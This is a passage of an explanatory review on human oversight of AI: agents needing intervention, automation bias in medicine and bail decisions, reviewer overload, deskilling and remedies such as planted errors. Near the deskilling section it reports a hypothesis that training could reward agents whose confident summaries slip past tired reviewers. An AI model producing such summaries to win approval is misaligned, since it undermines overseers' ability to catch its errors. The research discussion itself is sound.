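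Some systems keep corrections for later tasks. Magentic-UI can turn a completed task, including the user's messages, into a plan for similar ones. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) tested a related idea with eight Amazon engineers who handle software faults. An agent suggested how to deal with each fault. After the engineers fixed it, the agent compared its suggestion with what they had done and proposed changes to the written instructions.

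The study covered 232 incidents over 17 weeks. The time to resolve automatic alarms fell during the first half but rose again towards the end, with weekly averages ranging from less than a day to almost 13 days. D'Antonio and Xie did not test the agent working alone, and many other factors affect how long a fault lasts, so the study provides little evidence about how much the engineers' corrections helped.

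### Research agents in 2026

AI companies now use agents for work that would take a person hours or days. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes.

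Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that these tasks "required" an intervention. OpenAI says agents still need significant human steering, but its figure shows only that the successful tasks involved an intervention, so some might have succeeded without one.

The figure also doesn't show how often people intervened in tasks that failed. Suppose 60 of 100 tasks succeed, 33 of them with an intervention, and people also intervene in 30 of the 40 failures. The success rate would be 52% for tasks with an intervention and 73% for those without one. People tend to step in when a task is already going badly, so the lower rate wouldn't mean that the interventions did harm. To measure their effect, OpenAI would have to run similar tasks with and without human help.

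OpenAI gives no figure for how long the interventions took. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The experts in ProSoftArena watched their agents continuously, but OpenAI's researchers could not do that for every agent at this ratio.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what research agents can do with almost no steering. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

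People intervened only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agent, extend the deadline by 24 hours, and ask for clearer writing. None of this changed the direction of the research.

The agents did all of the engineering and fixed nearly every technical fault themselves, including repeated crashes on four rented machines. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The formula for compounding errors assumes that nothing repairs a mistake, which was clearly wrong for these faults.

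The two agents made errors of judgment. One planned to spend 42 hours exploring different approaches but settled on one after five. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small tests, and never fundamentally changed course. They finished with more than half of their model budgets unspent.

AI reviewers found many of the same faults in the agents' work as the original researchers did, and the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended accepting a draft. But the reviews listed the most serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the experiments. A human supervisor might have helped most by telling the agents which criticisms mattered.

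Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on the same questions and may have preferred their own approaches. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, reproduced nearly all the failures. But the researchers didn't test agents with expert guidance, so their results can't show how much it would have helped.

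Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested such guidance on a different research task in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They had an agent create benchmarks for other AI agents and varied how much direction people gave it. A good benchmark is difficult but fair, so lower scores by the agents that attempt it indicate a better benchmark, provided it is valid.

Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 out of 100 on the benchmark that the agent created without human direction. The researchers then asked the agent for a benchmark on whether an author's reply resolves a reviewer's objection. Claude scored 83.1 on the version made from a one-sentence description of the aim, and 65.9 on the version made from detailed instructions and source material the researchers had selected. On a benchmark about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, it scored 90.7 with the short description and 84.4 with the detailed one.

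These comparisons don't isolate the effect of human direction. There was only one undirected run, and the agent chose its own subject for it. The agent also received better source material when it was given detailed instructions. The AI model that created the benchmarks also judged their quality, although the researchers used other models to check their difficulty.

A separate test of guidance mid-task avoided some of these problems. The researchers let the agent develop a benchmark for five rounds, then split the project into two versions with the same aim and source material. An expert guided one version while the agent continued the other alone, and the guided version produced the harder benchmark. This is more direct evidence that correcting an agent midway can help, but it comes from one project.

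## Why reviewers miss AI errors and overrule correct answers

Doctors and judges who review an AI's advice often accept its wrong answers and overrule its correct ones, sometimes in the same session.

### Noticing, weighing and acting

Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing a carpenter a loan because her income fell in the spring, but her bank statements show that a large customer paid her late. To correct the mistake, the loan officer has to read the statements and notice the conflict, weigh her reading of them against the model's record on similar applicants, and then act on her conclusion. Even if she is sure the model is wrong, she might let the refusal stand, because an override means writing a justification and taking the blame if the carpenter defaults.

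Automation bias can affect each step. An officer makes an error of omission when they miss a problem because the model didn't flag it, and an error of commission when they follow a recommendation despite seeing evidence against it. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake of relying on the model too little, by rejecting good advice or giving it too little weight. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of both problems.

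Evidence on the final step comes from American courts, where some bail judges receive an algorithm's advice on whether to release defendants before trial. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright finds that recommendations affect decisions independently of the predictions behind them. The results fit the idea that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge, who may, for instance, expect less blame if a defendant released on a recommendation commits another crime.

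### Doctors with a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice when an AI stops working. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced physicians. Each listened to 40 heartbeat recordings and classified them as normal or abnormal, with an AI's recommendation for each one. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests.

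The researchers had scripted the AI's answers. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The others classified the recording first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Psychologists call the second procedure cognitive forcing because it makes people think about a case before they see any advice.

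| | First ten recordings | Last ten recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 90% | 0% |
| Accuracy of all participants with the AI | 81% | 58% |
| Participants who saw the AI's answer first | – | 65% |
| Participants who judged first | – | 52% |
| Average confidence in their own answer (1 to 5) | 3.39 | 3.04 |
| Average trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.03 |

Participants made both kinds of mistake. On the first ten recordings, they were 81% accurate, compared with 90% for the AI alone. By the override formula, they must have overruled at least 9.5% of the AI's correct answers. On the last ten, every AI answer was wrong, so their 58% accuracy means they corrected 58% of the AI's errors and accepted the other 42%.

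Because there were only two possible answers, participants who noticed that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by giving the opposite answer each time. But after the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) reported a decline.

The accuracy of the participants who judged first, without the AI's help, did not change significantly over the 40 recordings, so the later recordings were probably no harder. From the second set of ten onwards, accuracy with the AI was higher than the AI's own accuracy but lower than this unaided accuracy. The reviewers therefore did better than the failing AI, but patients would have been better off if the doctors had never seen its advice.

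Participants who judged first also became less confident in their initial answers, even though those answers were no less accurate. Their confidence had clearly fallen by the third set of recordings, but trust in the AI had not clearly fallen until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led doctors to question their own judgment before the AI's.

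The experiment was an artificial test of oversight. The AI's reliability collapsed within 40 recordings, always in the same order, and each level of reliability lasted only ten recordings, which gave participants little time to detect a pattern. In the last set, the researchers also paired each sound with an image of a different heartbeat as an extra warning sign, so they can't separate the effect of this mismatch from the effect of the wrong answers. Participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information. Schlicker and colleagues expect fatigue and time pressure to make oversight harder in practice, and real malfunctions may be subtler.

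### Does experience protect reviewers?

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. There was no AI, and the researchers had made some of the suggested ratings wrong on purpose. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

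Experience therefore reduced automation bias, but even the most experienced radiologists were still strongly affected. The figures compare readings made with correct and incorrect advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without any. Sánchez's review of AI in medical diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), treats simulated readings like these as a source of hypotheses, because radiologists may behave differently in an experiment than when a patient is waiting.

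A smaller experiment found that false alarms did not sway the most experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI's marks but only 23% with them. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the difference between the moderately and very experienced readers could easily be chance. In the heart-sound experiment, neither work experience nor self-rated skill changed the results.

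### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

The largest of these experiments found that radiologists gave a good AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. Along with the X-ray, they saw an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. Because there is often no definitive test for these conditions, the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with five specialists, counting a condition as present if the specialists' average estimate of its probability was above 50%.

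The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but it lacked the clinical history, which reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. When radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own about 18% closer to them, but on average they became no more accurate.

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when its estimate was in the uncertain middle range. The AI's advice also helped radiologists who were unsure without it, but it made those who were confident without it that the condition was absent less accurate.

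To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula for how a radiologist updates her opinion. It uses odds, so a probability of 80% becomes odds of 4 to 1:

odds after seeing the AI = (her own odds)<sup>*d*</sup> × (the AI's likelihood ratio)<sup>*b*</sup>

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the AI's evidence. It is how many times more likely the AI is to produce that estimate when the condition is present than when it is absent. A radiologist who combined independent evidence correctly would have *b* = *d* = 1. The estimates from the experiment were *d* = 0.88 and *b* = 0.26, so radiologists gave their own opinion almost full weight and the AI's evidence much less.

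For example, suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient has a condition, and the AI provides independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. She should raise her estimate to 80%, but with *b* = 0.26 she raises it only to 59%.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that a reviewer whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight benefits less from its advice but does no worse than without it. The harm came from a second mistake. Radiologists treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray. Such double counting can occur whenever a person and a model share evidence, and it can push a reviewer in the wrong direction.

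Suppose one patient in ten has a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray and puts the probability at 60%, while the AI, analysing the same shadow, puts it at 30%. If she treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence, she raises her own, because 30% is well above the usual 10%. But she has already taken the shadow into account, and the AI's lower figure is a reason to think she has read too much into it. In the experiment, radiologists raised their estimates on average when the AI's was between 20% and 60%, whereas the best combination of the two would have lowered them.

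So a reviewer can rely on an AI too little and still be misled by it. However, 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI's advice. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. According to research that Agarwal and colleagues cite, radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Experiments with scripted or retrospective cases may not show how professionals behave when their decisions have consequences. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 real bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overruled 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

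The law required these judges to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime. A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both assess risk equally well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

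Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers estimated this using the court's nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release people whom strict judges would detain, and the later conduct of those people shows how risky such defendants are. The researchers extrapolated from these differences between judges to the defendants the algorithm would have released.

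On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm alone. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. The other 10% did better with their overrides than the algorithm did alone.

The skilled judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar levels of risk and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also had similar political affiliations and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court that flagged judges with high override rates would therefore not find the ones who were making its decisions worse.

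Skilled judges seem to have differed from less skilled ones in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, skilled judges said they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting bail, while less skilled judges said they gave more to demographic factors. Court records show that the less skilled judges put too much weight on facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, detaining more low-risk defendants with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

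Angelova and colleagues describe this evidence about the judges' reasoning as suggestive. The comparison with the algorithm is firmer because it held under several methods of extrapolation and several definitions of misconduct, although no court ran the algorithm alone. The judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn from the defendant. Judges with more time might add more useful information.

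### Physicians with language models

Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it. The difference was not statistically significant, even though a language model can discuss a case with a physician, which might make its advice easier to weigh than a numerical score. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

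*A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* examined physicians' chat logs from two randomised trials and found that no way of entering a case was associated with higher scores. Some physicians pasted in the whole case, while others selected parts of it, wrote a summary or typed short queries as they would into a search engine. Giving the model too little information about the patient therefore does not seem to explain the problem. The paper suggests that how physicians interpret the model's answers may matter more, which would mean the problem arises when they weigh those answers.

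In a later trial, reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had clinicians work with a customised version of GPT. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then wrote a synthesis that pointed out where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each view. This should help clinicians notice conflicts, since they don't have to look for them.

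The trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, reports results for 70 clinicians. Those using conventional resources were 75% accurate. Accuracy was significantly higher with AI, at 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the clinician did. The AI alone scored 90%.

The trial therefore found augmentation but no synergy. The differences between the AI alone and the clinicians who worked with it were not statistically significant, but a trial of this size could miss a real gap of five points. The trial also can't show how much the written comparison contributed, because clinicians in the control group had no AI. A group with an ordinary chatbot would have separated the benefit of the comparison from that of the AI's knowledge.

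### Asking for the human's judgment first

Two randomised studies tested whether reviewers are more accurate when they record their own opinion before seeing the AI's answer, a step meant to stop their opinion drifting towards it. Neither study found an improvement.

In the heart-sound experiment, participants who judged first were 52% accurate on the last ten recordings, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The paper reports no separate test of this gap, and the spread of the scores implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 27 percentage points, so the result is better evidence that judging first didn't help than that it did harm. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who judged first were three percentage points less accurate than those who saw the AI's opinion first, but this difference was also not significant.

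Recording an opinion ensures that the reviewer has a view that can conflict with the AI's, but she still has to decide which one to believe. In the heart-sound experiment, doctors wrote down correct answers and then abandoned them.

A clinician's opinion can also influence a language model's answer. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports a later analysis of 58 cases from Everett and colleagues' trial. Although the researchers had instructed the AI to reason independently, its output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. A clinician who sees the AI agree with her may take this as confirmation when it has partly copied her answer. Developers could prevent this by withholding the clinician's opinion until the AI has produced its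 own.

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's advice is still useful for measuring the effect of that advice. Schlicker and colleagues could discover that the AI's advice was making doctors' answers worse only because they had the participants' unaided answers for comparison. A hospital could make the same check by collecting unaided answers for a sample of cases.

### Explanations and uncertainty

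The pooled experiments before 2024 found no significant benefit, on average, from giving reviewers explanations, which are meant to help them tell good advice from bad. One reason may be that a wrong answer can come with a plausible explanation.

The format of an AI's explanation could affect how accurately physicians diagnose. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared physicians who received a language model's advice in different formats with physicians who received none. The model's standard output raised accuracy by 5.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 11.8), and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0). Neither gain was clearly different from zero, although the paper reports that format had a large effect overall. A hospital would therefore need to test the format it plans to use.

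Showing reviewers how uncertain the AI is doesn't always help, although it seems a more direct remedy because they can see when to rely on their own judgment. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment saw the AI's advice as probabilities, and they became less accurate in the cases where those probabilities showed that the AI was unsure. A reviewer who knows that an estimate is uncertain may still not know how much of it she has already taken into account.

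Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence correctly, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's estimate. They calculated the best division of cases from their experimental data but did not test it in a clinic. They also found that if radiologists did combine the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with the AI's help.

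### Training, scrutiny and feedback

Reviewers still made these mistakes in the studies that trained them. Agarwal and colleagues gave their radiologists instructions, a video, data on the AI's performance and 50 example cases, then made them pass a comprehension test. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy. These results don't show whether the participants would have done worse without training.

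Angelova and colleagues propose teaching judges which facts outside the algorithm are worth considering, such as whether a defendant can afford bail. Such training would address the weakness they found in the less skilled judges, but they haven't tested it.

Raising the stakes for reviewers did not clearly improve their decisions in two studies. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a chance to win a $120 bonus for accuracy, but it made no significant difference to the results. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined judges facing competitive elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little. Public scrutiny changed the judges' decisions but did not make them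 better at recognising the algorithm's errors.

Radiologists with a realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from AI, which suggests that feedback on past overrides could help reviewers learn when to trust it. None of the pooled experiments before 2024 tested the effect of such feedback directly.

Feedback from ordinary work can mislead reviewers. A judge hears about the defendant who commits a crime after release, but never learns that someone she detained would have caused no trouble. The less skilled judges' reaction to violent cases suggests that single, memorable outcomes can make decisions worse. A summary of all of a reviewer's overrides would be more informative if it included a fair estimate of the outcomes nobody observed.

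It would also need enough overrides to show whether more than half were right, since half is the break-even point when there are two possible answers. If 60% of a reviewer's overrides are right in the long run, a sample of 50 would put the figure between about 46% and 74%, which doesn't rule out guessing. A sample of 200 would narrow the range to between 53% and 67%. The average judge in the bail study made about 110 overrides in nearly three and a half years.

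## Workload, time and loss of skill among reviewers

Even reviewers who know when to distrust an AI need time to examine its outputs. If a bank's model makes 4,000 loan decisions a day and each takes three minutes to check, reviewing them all takes 200 hours. That would fill an eight-hour day for 25 people, with no time left for breaks, training or difficult files.

### When volume grows and the staff does not

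Suppose the model is 90% accurate, and the officers correct half of its errors but wrongly change 5% of its correct answers. Each day they fix 200 errors and introduce 180. Their 200 hours of work prevent a net 20 errors, or one for every ten hours.

If applications double to 8,000 a day and the bank hires no one, it can keep the three-minute check and let the backlog grow by 4,000 files a day. It can have officers check only half the files, preferably those where the model is least confident. Or it can cut the check to 90 seconds. Outsiders are least likely to notice the shorter check, because no backlog forms and an officer still approves every file.

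If officers in a hurry correct 40% of the model's errors and still wrongly change 5% of its correct answers, they would fix 320 errors a day and introduce 360, so the bank would do better with the model alone. If they respond to the pressure by approving everything, the bank gets the same accuracy as the model alone while still paying 25 salaries.

### Insurance claims at 1.2 seconds each

In 2023, the news outlet ProPublica reported an extreme case at Cigna, an American health insurer. Cigna's PxDx system checked each procedure against a list of the diagnoses that the company accepted for it, and company doctors then rejected the mismatches in batches. PxDx applied a fixed list and was more than a decade old, but the doctors had the same role as people who review an AI's outputs.

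Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors never saw the patients' records. Reviewing 300,000 claims at that speed takes 100 hours, whereas spending three minutes on each would take 15,000 hours, or two months' work for about 47 doctors.

The savings depended on this speed. Former executives said processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to reject 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim, which is probably less than individual review would have cost. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they cleared PxDx cases.

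Cigna disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system sped up payment for routine screenings and that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. The records don't show how many rejections were wrong. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so a low number of successful appeals would reveal little about accuracy.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to proceed. According to Mondaq, he cited plan terms that required a "medical director" to decide whether care was necessary. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but let the patients amend them. Courthouse News notes that a ruling at this stage decides only whether a claim is plausible.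 *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent 3 million people.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software provides more systematic evidence of what happens when AI increases the amount of work to review. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. They counted pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues usually review before the developer merges them into the shared code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

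The company reached the goal in ten months. By then, it labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Since early 2025, the total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
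| A human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that roughly nine times as many pull requests as before received no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many without comment. Reviewers' capacity for careful reading seems to have stayed about the same, while the extra pull requests got a quick approval or no human review.

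Developers merged 85% of their pull requests at the end of the study, down from 91% earlier. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) also fell slightly. According to He and colleagues, these results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but both measures miss many defects.

The merge rate is a poor measure of how carefully people review, because a reviewer who approves everything keeps it high. The revert rate is a better measure, but it rises only if someone notices a fault and undoes the change instead of repairing it. Suppose weaker review raises the number of faulty changes from 10 to 20 per 1,000, and developers revert one faulty change in ten. Reverts would rise by only one per 1,000 changes, which would be easy to miss among reverts made for other reasons.

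The stable rates could mean that automated review caught the faults people used to catch, that human review had never prevented many reverts, or that the faults had not yet surfaced. To find out, the company would have to assign similar changes at random to human review, AI review or both, and then look for defects.

Evidence on code review in public software projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most contributions people made with AI closed without explicit review. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading open-source AI projects produced more code while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than those from people. If AI writes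 longer pull requests, each can receive more comments even as comments per line fall. These counts don't measure whether the comments identified real faults.

### Why rare errors are harder to spot

The EDPS warns that reviewers become less vigilant when a system rarely makes obvious mistakes. It gives the example of an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to supervise the car, was watching a television show on her phone.

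Even an attentive reviewer has trouble with rare errors. Suppose she suspects a mistake in 50% of the AI's wrong answers and 5% of its correct ones. If the AI is 99% accurate, then in 1,000 cases she will have about five justified suspicions and 50 false alarms. Because only about one in 11 of her suspicions is right, she may learn to ignore them. That would improve average accuracy if all mistakes were equally serious, but she would no longer catch any of the AI's errors.

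Long experience with a helpful system can also make people worse at noticing its errors. Spatola (2026) describes his own research on this in an opinion article, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. Over time, people relied more on AI that gave direct answers than on AI that supported their deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors.

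### Losing the skill to check

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial control systems, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how operators who monitor a machine instead of doing the job gradually lose the skills they need to check it or take over from it. Designers also leave operators the tasks they could not automate, which are often the hardest. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) quotes her conclusion that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

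A loan officer who has assessed thousands of ordinary applications can recognise an unusual one. If a model takes over the ordinary applications, she gradually loses that practice, and a new officer never gets it. The bank might not notice while its experienced officers remain, because they still use skills they learned before it adopted the model.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tested whether experienced doctors lose skill in this way. They studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The doctors then performed some colonoscopies with the AI and others without it. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI's introduction with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The share in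 which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. The heavier workload could have reduced detection. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, which was also below the earlier unaided rate and suggests that the patients or working conditions may have changed too. The study measured how well doctors worked without AI, not how well they caught its mistakes.

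In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, summarised by Bodkin and colleagues, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at understanding, reading and debugging code than those who learned without it. They were also not significantly faster on average. People who learn a job with AI may therefore never acquire the skills needed to review the AI's work.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They add that this could affect training. If a tired reviewer approves confident summaries without checking them, and a developer treats those approvals as a sign of success, training will favour agents that write such summaries. Future reviewers would then find errors even harder to spot. Mitchell and colleagues did not test this proposed mechanism.

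Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that a search engine gives users results to evaluate, whereas an AI agent takes actions that users have to follow and authorise as it works. They are replying to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The difference explains why agents are harder to supervise, but not how much practice could help.

### What reviewers need

The EDPS recommends many of the same remedies as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi. Some have experimental support, but others are inferred from cases where oversight failed.

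Reviewers need enough time for the judgment they have to make. The EDPS notes that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than deciding whether it shows an offence. It cites aviation research in which time pressure made automation bias worse, but it doesn't say how much time is enough. A bank could find out by giving officers different amounts of time to review files with known outcomes.

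Reviewers also need evidence that the AI did not use. Agarwal and colleagues' study gives this some support, since radiologists made smaller errors when they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors had no such evidence because they never saw the patients' records.

A reviewer who finds an error must be able to stop the decision without being penalised. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to decide how much support each job seeker received. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016–2019), many employees processed automated debt notices without proper review because managers set targets for the number issued. The EDPS describes both cases.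 Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose removing such targets and barring people who benefit from an approval from acting as reviewers. The cases make these proposals plausible, but neither case includes a comparison with offices that adopted them.

To keep their skills, reviewers need regular practice without AI. If each of the bank's 25 officers spent half a day a week assessing files unaided, the bank would lose capacity for about 400 reviews a day, but it could compare the officers' unaided decisions with the model's. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend such practice but cite no trial showing that it makes people better at reviewing AI. Showing reviewers examples of the system's failures during training has more support. The EDPS says research has found that this can reduce automation bias.

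Other proposals have had less success or would cost more. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the AI's, but this did not improve accuracy in either of the two randomised studies of clinicians. The EDPS suggests having a second person check important decisions. If the bank did this for every application, it would need 50 reviewers instead of 25.

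Finally, organisations need to measure how well reviewers perform, and counting how often they override the system is not enough. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. This could be because the system was usually right or because officers rarely questioned it.

Planted errors can help distinguish these possibilities. In X-ray screening, a technique called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats at unpredictable times, and the screener learns immediately whether she caught them. This also makes the threats she is looking for less rare. If a bank planted five errors a day among an officer's 160 files, it would have 100 tests after 20 working days, enough to estimate the share she catches to within about ten percentage points. The planted errors would have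 to resemble the model's real ones, and the bank would have to remove any she missed before they affected an applicant.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose using planted errors to decide when a reviewer needs a break or retraining. They also suggest two new, untested measures: whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and whether an agent's writing changes as reviewers tire. They warn that employers could use such monitoring for workplace surveillance.

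Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people understand work they have accepted from an AI. An independent auditor would choose a piece of AI research or development and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If they could not explain it, they would have to stop developing it until they could. In experiments by Mosier and others, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Bodkin and colleagues cite these experiments and expect the prospect of an audit to have a similar effect, but they have not tested the audits.

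## Human discretion and differences in treatment between groups

A reviewer who overrules an AI can change both the number of mistakes and who is affected by them. Her overrides can narrow or widen a disparity between groups, depending on whose cases she changes.

### How overrides change a disparity

Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing 30 of 100 applicants from group A and 20 of 100 from group B, a gap of ten percentage points. If loan officers reverse ten refusals, all from group A, the gap disappears. If all ten are from group B, the gap doubles to 20 points. The officers override the model ten times in both cases, so the effect of overrides on fairness cannot be determined from their number.

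Officers might narrow the gap because they have information the model lacks. If more people in group A are self-employed and the model overestimates the risk of irregular income, an officer who asks about it will reverse more refusals in group A. She may also correct errors in the data, such as a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. This narrows the gap if such errors hurt group A more often. Or she may know that one group's records overstate its risk and allow for that.

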